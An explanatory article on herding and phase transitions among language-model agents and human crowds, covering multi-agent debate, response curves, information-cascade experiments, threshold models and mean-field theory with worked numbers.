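# Herding and phase transitions among language-model agents that see each other's answers

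## What would a herding phase transition among language-model agents be?

A language model is a computer program that continues text by calculating how likely each possible next word is, drawing one, and repeating. A language-model agent is a running copy of such a model with a task and instructions. Developers often run several agents on one task and show each agent the others' answers, and these groups often end up agreeing on one answer. Physicists who study voting, fashion and applause have models in which human crowds behave similarly. In some of those models, a divided crowd becomes united at a definite strength of peer influence, much as water freezes at a definite temperature.

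In a herding phase transition, a group of language-model agents that stays divided while peer influence is weak would settle on one side once that influence passes a critical strength, even if nothing favours that side. The possibility matters to anyone who builds such groups, because a small change in the agents or in who sees whose answers could then make the group behave very differently. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists this risk under network effects.

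### How agents come to see each other's answers

The best-known arrangement is multi-agent debate, which Du and colleagues set out in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes the usual steps. Each agent first answers the same question alone and gives its reasoning. In the next round, each agent gets a prompt containing its own earlier response, the other agents' responses, and a request for an updated answer. After a fixed number of rounds, the majority answer becomes the group's answer. Agents can also speak in turn, as in *When Order Matters* (2026). The first agent answers alone, the second reads that answer, and the third reads both earlier answers.

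In a debate, peers influence an agent through both their arguments and their choices. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, removed the arguments. Their agents choose between two meaningless labels, and half the group starts with each. The program picks an agent at random, shows it a list of all the other agents and their current labels, and asks which label it wants to support. The agent has no memory and isn't shown its own label, so it has little besides its peers' choices to base its answer on. The program records the reply and picks another agent. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, kept the rounds of a debate but, like De Marzo et al., passed on only the agents' choices.

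### Agreement, conformity, herding and cascades

If ten agents all answer "yes", we can't tell from the tally alone whether they influenced one another or would each have said "yes" anyway. De Marzo and colleagues found that models offered the labels "Yes" and "No" lean strongly towards "Yes", and a group with that leaning would agree even if its members never saw one another's answers.

In social psychology, conformity usually means an individual's tendency to adopt a peer's opinion (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2025, *Opinion dynamics*). To detect it in an agent, an experimenter changes the peers' answers, holds everything else fixed and checks whether the agent's own answer changes. Herding occurs when many agents conform and their answers bunch together as a result.

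Economists use "herding" more loosely. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) define a herd as any run of events in which everyone behaves alike from some point on, and they warn that "herding" has several meanings even within their own field. An information cascade is narrower. It starts when earlier choices have become so one-sided that each new chooser does best to follow them regardless of their own private information, so later choices reveal nothing new.

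A herd can form without a cascade. If people could see their predecessors' private evidence as well as their actions, evidence would accumulate and everyone would settle on the right option without anyone ignoring their own evidence. Agents choosing between two meaningless labels have no private evidence to ignore, so they can herd but cannot be in a cascade in the strict sense.

### Group opinion and the response curve

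Suppose ten agents choose between K and Z, and seven hold K. The group opinion, written m, is the share holding K minus the share holding Z, so here m is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. An even split gives 0, and unanimity gives +1 or −1. Each agent that moves from Z to K raises m by 0.2. The absolute value of m measures the degree of agreement, regardless of which option leads.

The response curve describes a single agent. Show one of the ten the answers of its nine peers, ask it many times at every possible split, and record how often it picks K. A flat line means that the peers have no effect. A rising line means conformity, and a vertical step at the halfway mark would mean that the agent always joins the majority. De Marzo and colleagues found that most of the models they tried fit one S-shaped formula,

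P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)],

where P is the probability of picking K, m is the group opinion of the peers, and tanh is a standard function that climbs smoothly from −1 to +1. The number β is the majority force, the steepness of the curve. For an agent with nine peers the formula gives these chances of picking K:

| Peers holding K, out of nine | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak majority force (β = 0.5) | 53% | 58% | 64% | 69% | 73% |
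| Strong majority force (β = 2) | 61% | 79% | 90% | 96% | 98% |

An agent may also have its own bias h, which shifts the curve sideways. With h = 0.2, an agent whose peers are evenly split answers as an unbiased agent would if 60% of its peers held K.

### Continuous transitions, jumps and crossovers

A phase transition is a change from one kind of behaviour to another as some parameter passes a particular value. Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, distinguishes two types. In a continuous transition, the quantity of interest grows from zero without a jump. For example, a magnet's magnetisation is zero above its critical temperature and grows gradually as the magnet cools below it. In an abrupt, or first-order, transition, the quantity jumps from one value to another.

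For an unbiased group, the parameter is the strength of peer influence and the quantity is the size of m. Below the critical point, the group fluctuates around an even split. Just above it, a lasting majority appears and grows as influence rises. Crossing the critical point therefore does not make the group unanimous, and De Marzo and colleagues describe a middle range in which a group keeps a clear majority without ever fully agreeing.

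An example with ten agents shows how a jump can happen. Suppose all ten hold Z while outside evidence for K grows in equal steps. The first agent needs one step of evidence to switch, the second needs two, and so on up to ten. If the agents ignore each other, one switches per step. If each switch counts as half a step of extra evidence for the remaining agents, about two switch per step. If it counts as a full step, the first switch triggers the second, the second triggers the third, and all ten switch at step 1.

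In *Theory of collective opinion shifts*, Michard and Bouchaud analyze the general case for large populations. Each individual in their model switches opinion abruptly at a threshold, but the average opinion changes smoothly when imitation is weak and jumps only when imitation exceeds a critical strength. The more varied the individuals are, the stronger imitation must be to cause a jump.

Strictly, only an infinite group can have a phase transition. Kadanoff explains why for magnets. The quantities that describe a finite system are built from finite sums of smooth functions, and such sums have no breaks. In a finite system the change is steep but rounded, and it gets steeper as the system grows.

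In a group of agents, the rounding comes from chance. If ten agents each toss a coin, m reaches 0.4 or more in one direction or the other about a third of the time, even though no agent influences another. These chance imbalances are typically about 1/√N for N agents, or 0.32 for ten and 0.03 for a thousand. Bouchaud (2012), in *Crises and collective socio-economic phenomena*, derives the same scaling for the noise in his model of interacting choosers. Okawa notes that debates usually involve three to ten agents, and therefore expects a crossover, a gradual change from disorder to agreement, instead of the sharp transition in the theory of large groups. Bias also rounds the transition, even in very large groups. If every agent leans slightly towards K, m is nonzero from the start, so there is no specific level of peer influence at which the group begins to take a side.

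So the claim that language-model agents have a phase transition can only mean that their behaviour approaches that of an infinite group as their number grows.

### Three meanings of "threshold"

Writers on this subject use "threshold" for three different quantities.

A single agent's flip threshold is the share of disagreeing peers at which it changes its answer half the time.

The critical point is a strength of influence, such as a value of β, rather than a proportion of agents. Above it, a large, unbiased group moves away from an even split.

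The tipping fraction is the share of the whole group that must be committed or initial adopters for everyone else to follow. *Indirect tipping* (2026) defines it as the smallest committed group that brings about global adoption. Toral and Tessone, in *Finite size effects in the dynamics of opinion formation*, analyse a case with initial adopters. People meet repeatedly in random groups of one to four, each group adopts its majority view, and ties always go to the same option. In a large population, everyone ends up adopting that option if more than about 21% hold it at the start.

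A sharp flip threshold in one agent does not imply that a group of such agents has a transition. If each of ten agents switches its answer whenever more than 80% of its peers disagree with it, and never otherwise, the group can stay divided permanently. When the agents start five against five, each one faces disagreement from five of its nine peers, or 56%, so nobody switches. When they start seven against three, each agent in the minority faces 78% disagreement, which is still too little to make it switch.

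Smooth individual curves can produce a phase transition, although this sharp one does not. Suppose a very large group has the S-shaped curve from the table, everyone revises at once, and K starts with a slight lead of 55 to 45, so m = 0.1. With β = 0.5, the lead roughly halves every round and dies away. With β = 2, m rises to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64 and 0.85 in successive rounds and settles near 0.96, with about 98 agents in 100 choosing K. Both curves are smooth, but for this type of curve a small lead shrinks when β is below 1 and grows when β is above 1.

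### What would count as evidence

Agreement at the end of a run is only weak evidence that a group of agents went through something like a phase transition. Five further observations would help show whether it did.

- The change sharpens as the group grows, and its location settles down. *Opinion dynamics on social proximity disordered networks* (2026) reports such steepening in simulated societies. It locates the critical point with the Binder cumulant, a number computed from the spread of m over many runs; plotted against the parameter, the curves for different group sizes cross near the critical point. The location matters as much as the steepness. When Toral and Tessone let people meet only their neighbours on a grid, every finite population had a clear tipping fraction, but it shrank towards zero as the population grew. An experimenter with one group size would have measured a threshold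 that does not exist in the limit.

- The same group, at the same settings, can stay in either of two opposite majorities. This is bistability. In a finite group a rare run of chance eventually carries it across, so the thing to measure is how long each majority lasts and whether that time lengthens quickly with group size.

- The outcome depends on history. Push a group slowly from Z towards K with an outside incentive, then slowly withdraw the incentive. In the model of Michard and Bouchaud, strong imitation makes the jump to K and the jump back occur at different levels of the incentive, an effect called hysteresis. Without imitation the path back retraces the path out.

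- Quantities near the critical point follow the right powers. These powers are the critical exponents, and whole families of systems share them. For agents on a square grid who see only their neighbours, *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the Ising model, the standard simple model of a magnet, as its yardstick. There the peak in the fluctuations of m grows as the side of the grid to the power 7/4, so doubling the side multiplies the peak by about 3.4. Michard and Bouchaud tried a test of this type on people. Their model predicts that the peak speed of an opinion shift falls as its duration to the power 2/3, where populations that differ only in how varied their members are would give a power of 1. They found 0.62 for European birth rates, 0.71 for the spread of mobile phones and 0.64 for the dying away of applause.

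- The effect disappears when the agents cannot see their peers. This is the cheapest check, and it guards against a simple mistake. Suppose an isolated agent picks K 60% of the time in a one-word answer, with the sampling temperature (the setting for how random the model's output is) at 1. Turn the temperature down to 0.2 and the same slight preference yields K about 88% of the time. A group of such agents goes from m = 0.2 to m = 0.77 as the randomness falls, which looks like order emerging from disorder, though no agent has seen another's answer.

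## When does copying take over among people who choose one after another?

The simplest setting for herding is a line of people who each choose once, after seeing what those ahead of them chose. In economists' theory of such lines, herding starts almost at once and there is no critical point, while physicists' theory does have a critical point, which experimenters have looked for among students. The threshold in this section is therefore a strength of influence, meaning the share of people in the line who copy.

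### A lead of two

In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published models of information cascades. Banerjee's model has many options, one of them good. The other has only two, A and B, and is easier to follow. One of the two is right, and at the start both are equally likely to be. Each person gets a private signal that points to the right option 70% of the time. Each also sees all the earlier choices, but not the signals behind them, and picks whichever option is more likely to be right.

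The first person follows their signal, so the second can infer that signal from the choice. If the second person's own signal agrees, they make the same choice. If it conflicts, the evidence balances exactly and the second person is indifferent. *Detection of phase transition in generalized Pólya urn in information cascade experiment* (Hino, Irie and colleagues, 2015) works through the version in which an indifferent person follows their own signal.

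Suppose the first two people both choose A. The third person now knows of two signals for A. Even if their own signal favours B, the odds on A are 7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7 = 7/3, a probability of 70%, so they choose A whatever their signal. The fourth person can work this out, so they learn nothing from the third choice and face the same calculation. Everyone afterwards also chooses A, so a lead of two starts a cascade that rests on two people's evidence, however long the line becomes.

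If the first two people choose differently, the third is back in the position of the first. In each pair, both signals are right with probability 0.49, both are wrong with probability 0.09, and they conflict with probability 0.42. A conflict only delays the cascade, so the eventual cascade is wrong with probability 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 16%. The chance that ten people choose without starting a cascade is about 1%.

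Copying makes someone far down the line right 84% of the time instead of 70%. The error rate depends on what people do when they are indifferent. In the original two-option model they toss a coin, and with the same signals about 25% of cascades are wrong.

This model has no critical strength of influence, because the evidence alone determines how much weight each person gives to others. The only parameter is the quality of the signal, q. As q rises from ½ to 1, the chance of a wrong cascade, (1 − q)²/[q² + (1 − q)²], falls smoothly from 50% to zero.

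Hino and colleagues make the same point by measuring how much the first choice affects one very far down the line. With signals that are right 70% of the time, a distant follower is right 95% of the time if the first person was right, and 59% if the first person was wrong. That gap of 36 percentage points changes with signal quality q but stays above zero for every imperfect signal, so there is no signal quality at which the group starts or stops depending on its first member.

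### Mixing people who know with people who copy

A critical point appears when some people only copy and others never do. *Digital herders and phase transition in a voting model* (Hisakado and Mori, 2011) describes a model in which a share p of the voters are herders, who have no information of their own and rely only on earlier votes. The rest are independents, who ignore earlier votes and pick the right option with probability q. Herders and independents arrive in random order, and each votes once.

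Let Z be the share of votes so far that went to the right option, and let f(Z) be the chance that a herder picks it. The next vote goes to the right option with probability (1 − p)q + p f(Z). If that number is above Z, the running share tends to rise, and if it is below Z, the share tends to fall. The share can settle only where the two are equal:

Z = (1 − p)q + p f(Z).

Take herders who look at three earlier votes and follow the majority. All three votes are right with probability Z³, and exactly two are right with probability 3Z²(1 − Z), so f(Z) is the sum of those terms. Suppose also that the independents are uninformed and merely guess, so q = ½. In terms of the group opinion, m = 2Z − 1, the condition becomes

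m = p(3m − m³)/2.

An even split, m = 0, always satisfies this. Dividing by m gives two further solutions, m = ±√(3 − 2/p), which exist only if p is above 2/3. This threshold arises because herders follow the majority of three earlier votes, which turns a small lead among those votes into a lead one and a half times as large among herders. The independents' guesses dilute that gain, so the overall lead shrinks if herders are fewer than two-thirds of the voters and grows if they are more. With 80% herders, the vote settles near 85 to 15, and chance decides which option leads.

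Hisakado, Nakayama and Mori (2023), in *Information cascade on networks and phase transitions*, find that the critical share of herders falls to 8/15, or 53%, when herders look at five votes, and approaches zero as they look at more. When the independent voters are uninformed, even a small share of herders can tip a long sequence of votes toward one option if they see enough of the earlier votes.

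The 2/3 holds if each herder samples from the whole history. The 2011 paper also reported a transition for herders who see only the latest few votes, but it used an approximation that treats votes as unrelated to one another. *Information cascade, Kirman's ant colony model, and kinetic Ising model* (Hisakado and Mori, 2014) corrected this result. A run of independents who happen to agree can always overturn the recent record, so the group keeps switching between a right majority and a wrong one. Switching can take an extremely long time. If herders see the latest 101 votes, half the voters are herders, and independents are right 60% of the time, a group needs about a million votes to escape a wrong majority, so an experimenter who collected a thousand votes would mistake that majority for a permanent one.

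### When can a wrong majority last?

Now let the herders see every earlier vote and follow the majority, and let the independents know something. While the right option leads, every herder votes for it and its share heads for p + (1 − p)q. While the wrong option leads, only independents vote for the right one, and its share heads for (1 − p)q. The wrong lead can sustain itself only if that number is below one half, which rearranges to

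p > 1 − 1/(2q).

When independents are right 70% of the time (q = 0.7), the critical share of herders is about 29%. With 20% herders, the independents' correct votes make up 56% of the total, so a wrong lead cannot last. With 50% herders, they make up 35%, and a wrong lead can last forever, depending on the first few votes. Hisakado and Mori's exact solution implies that about 27% of lines with 50% herders end in a lasting wrong majority. This proportion rises continuously from zero as the share of herders passes the critical value.

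The informed independents bias the group towards the right option, which makes the transition away from an even split gradual. The sharp change in this model comes when a lasting majority for the wrong option also becomes possible.

### Why copying in proportion is not enough

Even a large number of herders can fail to produce a lasting wrong majority. In an earlier model, from *Phase transition and information cascade in a voting model* (Hisakado and Mori, 2009), herders copy in proportion to the votes, so if 60% of earlier votes went to an option, a herder picks it with probability 60%. This is the same as copying one earlier voter at random. Then f(Z) = Z, and the condition for settling becomes Z = (1 − p)q + pZ. As long as there are any independents, the only solution is Z = q.

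On average these herders reproduce the existing split, while the independents gradually pull the total towards their own rate. Herders who look at two earlier votes and toss a coin when the votes differ also reproduce the split on average, because they choose an option whose current share is Z with probability Z² + Z(1 − Z) = Z. Herders enlarge a lead on average only if they follow the majority of at least three earlier votes.

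Proportional copying does slow the correction. The average gap between the running share and q shrinks as the number of votes to the power −(1 − p). With 90% herders (p = 0.9), making the line ten times longer removes only about a fifth of the remaining gap. A group of fifty with this mix could easily finish an experiment with a wrong majority that a longer line would have corrected. The transition is therefore hard to detect in people, because an experimenter has to distinguish a group that corrects itself very slowly from one that never will.

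### The quiz experiments

Mori, Hisakado and Takahashi (2011), in *Phase transition to two-peaks phase in an information cascade voting experiment*, tested the theory on 166 students in Japan. In 2010, 62 students at Kitasato University answered 100 questions, and in 2011, 104 students at Hokkaido University answered 120. The researchers divided the students in each experiment into two lines, with 31 people per line in the first and about 50 in the second. Students chose between two possible answers to each question, such as whether a mosquito or a honeybee beats its wings faster.

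In the 2011 experiment, students first answered alone. They then answered again after seeing how the previous 1, 5, 11 and 21 students had chosen, and finally after seeing the actual totals for everyone ahead of them.

The researchers could not choose who would herd, so they used the difficulty of the questions instead. They assumed that a student who knew an answer always gave it and ignored the others, while a student who did not know it guessed. If 70% of students were right when alone, then 40% knew the answer and 60% were herders on that question. By subtracting the votes of those who knew, the researchers obtained a response curve for the herders. For students who saw all earlier choices in 2011, the best fit was

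f(Z) = ½[1 + 0.761 tanh(3.80(Z − ½))].

The table sets this measured rule beside the two theoretical ones, with the chance that a herder picks an option in each cell.

| Earlier choosers holding the option | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying in proportion | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Students in the quiz | 50% | 64% | 74% | 81% | 85% | 86% |
| Following the majority of all votes | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

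The students conformed much less than strict majority followers would. Even when everyone before them had agreed, about one herder in seven chose differently. Hisakado and Mori had earlier concluded from 31 participants that almost all herders strictly follow the majority, but the measured curve does not support that.

Near an even split, however, the students exaggerated small leads. The steepness of their response there, in units of the majority force β, is 0.761 × 3.80/2, or about 1.45, above the critical value of 1. A long line of only such herders would drift away from an even split and settle near 82 to 18.

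Wrong majorities were common on the hard questions and absent on the easy ones. These are the 2011 results for students who saw all earlier choices:

| Right when answering alone | Estimated share of herders | Lines ending in a wrong majority |
|---|---|---|
| 45–55% | 97% | 16 of 43 |
| 55–65% | 79% | 9 of 46 |
| 65–75% | 63% | 2 of 45 |
| 75–85% | 42% | 0 of 33 |
| Above 85% | 21% or less | 0 of 13 |

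Mori and colleagues excluded another 60 lines, on questions that fewer than 45% of students got right alone. The wording or a popular misconception probably misled people on these questions before any copying began, and 49 of the 60 lines ended in a wrong majority. Including them would make herding look far more harmful than it was.

The rise in the table is gradual, and Mori and colleagues saw no clear evidence of a phase transition in it. Because lines of about 50 people would blur a sharp change, the researchers also tested whether lines facing equally hard questions grew more alike as more students answered. The variance of the share of right answers fell as the number of answers to the power −γ. γ was 1.43 on easy questions and 0.09 on the hardest, where doubling the length of the line would cut the variance by only about 6%. If γ were zero, wrong majorities would persist however many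 people answered. But the researchers fitted γ only from the twentieth answer to about the fiftieth, and that range is too short to distinguish 0.09 from zero.

### From fifty people to a million

Mori and colleagues found the critical point by computer, putting the fitted copying rule into the voting model and calculating the outcome for lines of up to a million voters. The calculation matched the experiment well for lines of 50. In longer lines, wrong majorities disappeared unless herders made up more than 93.4% of the line.

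Hisakado and Mori (2012), in *Two kinds of Phase transitions in a Voting model*, reached the same figure by solving the steady-state equation, so it is not an accident of the simulation. They also showed that the equation has the same form as the one for the Ising magnet. If the independents guess, a transition can occur only if the share of herders times the steepness of their curve exceeds 1. For the students' curve, the critical share would then be 69%. In the quiz it is 93.4%, because the independents know the answer and always vote for it.

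One assumption behind the 93.4% is that people follow the same copying rule on easy and hard questions. This has some independent support: *Bayesian Decision Making in Human Collectives with Binary Choices* (Eguíluz, Masuda and Fernández-Gracia, 2015) analysed two quiz experiments of this kind and found that the influence of peers was uncorrelated with difficulty.

The calculation is much less reliable for large counts. The students' curve became steeper as they saw more earlier choices, but the calculation keeps it fixed for every line longer than 21. Hisakado and Mori point out that if a herder treated each earlier vote as separate evidence, their curve would steepen without limit, since a lead of 600 to 400 is far stronger evidence than a lead of 6 to 4. If people's curves steepened in that way, and about 12% of herders still went against the majority, the critical share would be about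 57%. Nobody in these experiments saw a count much above 50, so the data are not enough to choose between 57% and 93%.

The data also can't establish whether the share of herders on a particular question is above or below the critical share. With about 50 answers per question, the estimated share on a hard question can easily be wrong by 14 percentage points.

In the quiz, people without information of their own copied steeply enough for the model to have a transition, and their wrong majorities could last through 50 choices. But the quiz did not show the transition itself, because lines of 31 and 50 people are too close in length to reveal whether the change sharpens as lines grow. Mori and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion "relies heavily" on the simulation and that all their subjects were university students.

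### Giving everyone a signal

In the quiz, the researchers also had to guess who knew the answers. Hino and colleagues avoided that problem by returning to the setup of the cascade model and asking 307 students which of two urns a computer had picked. Each student saw the colour of one ball from the urn and the running totals of earlier guesses. The researchers varied the mix of balls so that the colour indicated the correct urn 5/9, 6/9, 7/9 or 8/9 of the time. The lines averaged between 54 and 63 students.

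With the weakest signals, the averaged response curve had two settling points, one on each side of an even split. With the strongest signals, it had only one, on the correct side. Similarly, the first student's influence stayed at about 25 percentage points to the end of the line when signals were right 5/9 or 6/9 of the time, but faded when signals were better.

In the cascade model, the influence of early choices should never fade completely, because nobody in a cascade ever acts on a contrary signal again. But real students did, and late in the line their choices still correlated with their own signals, though less strongly than with the running totals. A group with good signals could therefore escape a wrong majority. This also explains why other laboratory studies had found cascades to be fragile, while wrong majorities in the quiz persisted. The quiz herders had no private evidence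 that could lead them to break from the majority.

Hino and colleagues conclude that a transition occurs as signals get worse. Comparing the weakest and strongest signals gives good evidence that private information determines whether a group corrects itself within about 60 choices. The evidence for a sharp boundary is weaker, because it again depends on extrapolating a fitted curve to a million choices. For signals that are right 6/9 of the time, that curve only just touches the line on which a group can settle, and the researchers could not be certain which side of the boundary the group was on. Even with the strongest signals, they estimate that they would need about 1,600 lines of people, four times as many as they had, to be sure that only one settling point exists.

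## How strong must peer influence be when everyone keeps revising?

People in a crowd, a market or a debate can keep changing their minds as they see what others do, unlike people in a line, who each choose once. In the standard model, a lasting majority forms even without any bias once the majority force β exceeds 1. "Threshold" in this section therefore mostly means a strength of influence, but the model best known to sociologists starts from the thresholds at which individuals flip.

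### A crowd of 100

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes a hypothetical crowd of 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person joins once the number of rioters reaches their threshold, and never leaves. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 starts the riot by breaking a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

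If the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, and the riot ends with one rioter. This change raises the average threshold only from 49.50 to 49.51. Yet a reporter would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as law-abiding citizens watching a troublemaker. Granovetter concludes that it is risky to infer what the members of a crowd wanted from what the crowd did.

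For any mix of thresholds, let F(r) be the share of people whose threshold is r or lower. If a share r is rioting now, a share F(r) will be rioting at the next step, and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. On a graph, that is where the curve F first meets the diagonal.

Granovetter applied this rule to thresholds that follow a bell curve around an average of 25. When the thresholds vary little, almost nobody is willing to start, and the riot stops at a handful of people. As their standard deviation rises, the final size of the riot grows slowly to about six people. At a standard deviation of about 12.2 it jumps to nearly 100, because the low part of the curve F now lies entirely above the diagonal and the two meet only near the top. By the same rule, a standard deviation of 12 gives about four rioters and 12.5 gives nearly everyone.

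### Adding chance to each decision

Real people don't always act at an exact threshold. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, replaced each fixed threshold with an S-shaped probability curve. A person joins half the time when participation equals their threshold, less often below it and more often above it. People can also leave after joining. At the noise level used most often in the paper, people went against their threshold about 3% of the time on average.

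Adding a little noise to people's decisions made most crowds more predictable. Macy and Evtushenko simulated 100 crowds of 100 people, with thresholds spread at Granovetter's critical standard deviation. With fixed thresholds, about a quarter of the riots reached nearly everyone and the rest failed. With a little noise, all of them reached everyone within 25 steps, because eventually somebody joined before their threshold was met and filled the gap that had stopped the riot. Crowds of 1,000 needed only ten steps, while crowds of ten remained unpredictable. So the extreme sensitivity to one person's threshold depends on people being perfectly consistent, and it matters less in large groups.

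Macy and Evtushenko's curve is the same S-shaped response curve that fits most language-model agents,

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh β(m + h)],

in different units. A threshold of 25% corresponds to a bias of h = 0.5, since the person is evenly torn when m = −0.5. Their usual noise level corresponds to β = 5, a very steep curve.

Bouchaud combines varied thresholds and random decisions in one model. A person's incentive to choose K is the sum of a private inclination, public information, and the influence of other people's choices. If inclinations vary and decisions are not random, the result is Granovetter's model. If everyone has the same inclination and decisions are random, the result is the model economists know from Brock and Durlauf's *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions* (2001) and physicists call the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet.

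Variety in people's thresholds affects a crowd much as noise does. When people follow their thresholds without noise, can both join and leave, and have thresholds on a bell curve centred on 50%, the crowd responds to its own split along a smooth S-shaped curve, even though each person switches abruptly. If the standard deviation is 20 percentage points, the curve's slope at an even split is about 2, the same as for identical noisy people with β = 2. At about 40 points the slope falls to 1, and a lasting majority becomes impossible.

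### Why the critical point is at β = 1

Brock and Durlauf describe people who choose individually but gain something from conforming. In Bouchaud's notation, the pull of the group is J times m, and a separate number measures how consistently people follow their incentives. The majority force β is half the product of J and that number, so doubling the weight people give to their peers raises β as much as halving the randomness of their choices. Bouchaud gives the critical value of that number as 2/J, which is equivalent to β = 1.

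To derive it, suppose a large group revises one randomly chosen agent at a time, and a share k holds K. K gains a supporter when the agent holds Z and picks K, which has probability (1 − k)P. It loses one when the agent holds K and picks Z, which has probability k(1 − P). The difference is P − k, so on average the group stops moving when k = P. Since m = 2k − 1, the condition for settling is

m = tanh β(m + h).

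This is called a mean-field condition, because each agent responds only to the group's average.

When h = 0, no option has an advantage, and an even split, m = 0, always satisfies the condition. *Information Theory and Statistical Physics* (2010) finds any other solutions by plotting the curve tanh(βm) and the line m on one graph. At the origin, the line has slope 1 and the curve has slope β. If β is below 1, the curve starts below the line and stays there, so every lead shrinks. If β is above 1, the curve starts above the line, so a small lead grows. The curve never rises past 1, so it must eventually cross the line, and the lead stops growing there. The curve and line also cross at the opposite value of m, where the other option leads by the same amount.

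At β = 0.8, the only solution is an even split. At β = 1.5, the group settles at m = 0.86 or −0.86, a majority of about 93 to 7. At β = 2, it settles at the 98 to 2 split from the earlier example, or its mirror image. The even split still satisfies the equation in the last two cases, but any chance imbalance pushes the group away from it.

The majority grows quickly just above the critical point. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) replaces the curve near m = 0 with its first two terms, βm − (βm)³/3, which gives

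m ≈ ±√(3(β − 1)/β³).

The transition is continuous, but the square root makes it steep. At β = 1.05, 5% above the critical point, the majority is already about 69 to 31.

Groups also change slowly near β = 1. A small lead takes about 1.4 rounds to halve at β = 0.5 and about 14 rounds at β = 0.95, where a round is the time it takes each agent to revise once on average.

Even when peer influence is above the critical point, the majority in a finite group can reverse by chance. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* also derives the probability of each value of m for a group of a given size. At β = 1.5, every 20 agents added make an even split about ten times less likely relative to the settled majorities. A group has to pass through an even split to change sides, so the typical time between reversals grows at about the same rate. Reversals are therefore common in a group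 of ten but practically never happen in a group of 200.

### What a bias changes

If every agent leans slightly towards K, then below the critical point the share of the group holding K rises smoothly with that lean, and peer influence amplifies the effect. With β = 0.8 and h = 0.1, an agent whose peers are evenly split picks K 54% of the time, but the group settles with about 67% holding K, because each agent that joins K makes the others slightly more likely to pick it.

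Above the critical point, a majority can also form against the lean. With β = 1.5 and h = 0.1, the condition for settling has three solutions. In one, 95% of the group holds K. In another, only 12% does, although every agent would favour K if its peers were evenly split. The third, at 34%, is unstable. A large group that starts with more than 34% holding K ends with a majority for K, and one that starts with less ends with a majority for Z.

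A stronger lean removes the majority for Z. On the graph, a larger h shifts the curve sideways until its lower part only touches the line, and then the two lower solutions merge and vanish. At the point of contact, two things are true:

- The curve and the line have the same height, so m = tanh β(m + h).
- They have the same slope. The slope of the curve is β(1 − m²), so β(1 − m²) = 1, which gives m = −√(1 − 1/β) for the majority against the lean.

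Putting this m back into the first condition gives the largest bias that an opposing majority can withstand:

|h| = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. Physicists call this boundary the spinodal. Inside it the group is bistable, and outside it the group always ends on the side it leans towards. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, derive the same boundary and apply it to language-model agents.

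The last column of the table gives the bias as the chance that an agent picks its favoured option when its peers are evenly split.

| Majority force (β) | Lasting majority without bias (m) | Largest bias an opposing majority withstands (h) | Choice of favoured option at that bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | none | none | – |
| 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.047 | 53% |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.138 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.266 | 74% |
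| 3 | 0.99 | 0.434 | 93% |

Just above the critical point, even a slight preference for one answer prevents a majority for the other. Further above it, at β = 3, a group can stay stuck on Z even if its agents would pick K 93% of the time when their peers are evenly split.

Chance can also end an opposing majority inside the boundary. Bouchaud notes that in a finite group the favoured majority is exponentially more probable, so given enough time, the group would nearly always have that majority.

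Granovetter's jump happens in the same way. His crowd has an average threshold of 25%, so it leans towards rioting, but it stays stuck with a large majority not rioting. In his example, this bias stays fixed while people's thresholds become more varied. The stuck majority disappears when the curve just touches the diagonal.

### Hysteresis

The same equation explains why a group's past matters. If β stays at 1.5 and a strong initial bias towards Z shifts slowly towards K, nearly everyone holds Z at first. The majority for Z sustains itself even after the bias passes zero, weakening gradually until h reaches 0.138, when 21% of the group holds K. Beyond that point the equation has no solution with a Z majority, and the group jumps to about 96% for K.

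If the bias now shifts back, the majority for K lasts past 0.138, until h falls to −0.138. Between these two values, groups with the same response curve and bias can have either majority, depending on which side they came from. Individual agents need no memory for this, since the past affects them only through the current split. At β = 0.8, the curve meets the line only once for every bias, so the group returns along the same path.

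### Following only a unanimous group

The tanh curve is one possible rule for conforming, and other rules can produce an abrupt transition even without any bias. In the q-voter model, an agent changes its opinion only when q randomly chosen peers all agree. Nyczka, Sznajd-Weron and Cisło (2012) added occasional independence in *Phase transitions in the q-voter model with two types of stochastic driving*. With probability p, the chosen agent ignores its peers and tosses a fair coin to decide whether to switch. Otherwise it adopts the q peers' opinion if they are unanimous and keeps its own if they are not.

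Suppose K is slightly ahead, with a share ½ + x. Independent agents reduce this lead at the rate px. Conforming agents increase it at the rate (1 − p)(q − 1)x/2^(q−1), because unanimous groups for K are slightly more common than unanimous groups for Z. The two rates balance at

p = (q − 1)/(q − 1 + 2^(q−1)).

The critical p is 1/3 for q = 3 and 1/5 for q = 5. The lead grows when p is below this value and disappears when p is above it. p is the share of decisions made independently, rather than a share of agents, since any agent may act independently on one occasion and conform on the next.

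Requiring more peers to agree makes a lasting majority harder to form, because five peers are unanimous less often than three. Agents must conform in at least 67% of decisions when three peers have to agree (q = 3) and in 80% when five do (q = 5). In the line of voters, however, looking at more votes lowered the critical share of herders, because those herders followed a simple majority and a larger sample shows more reliably which option is ahead.

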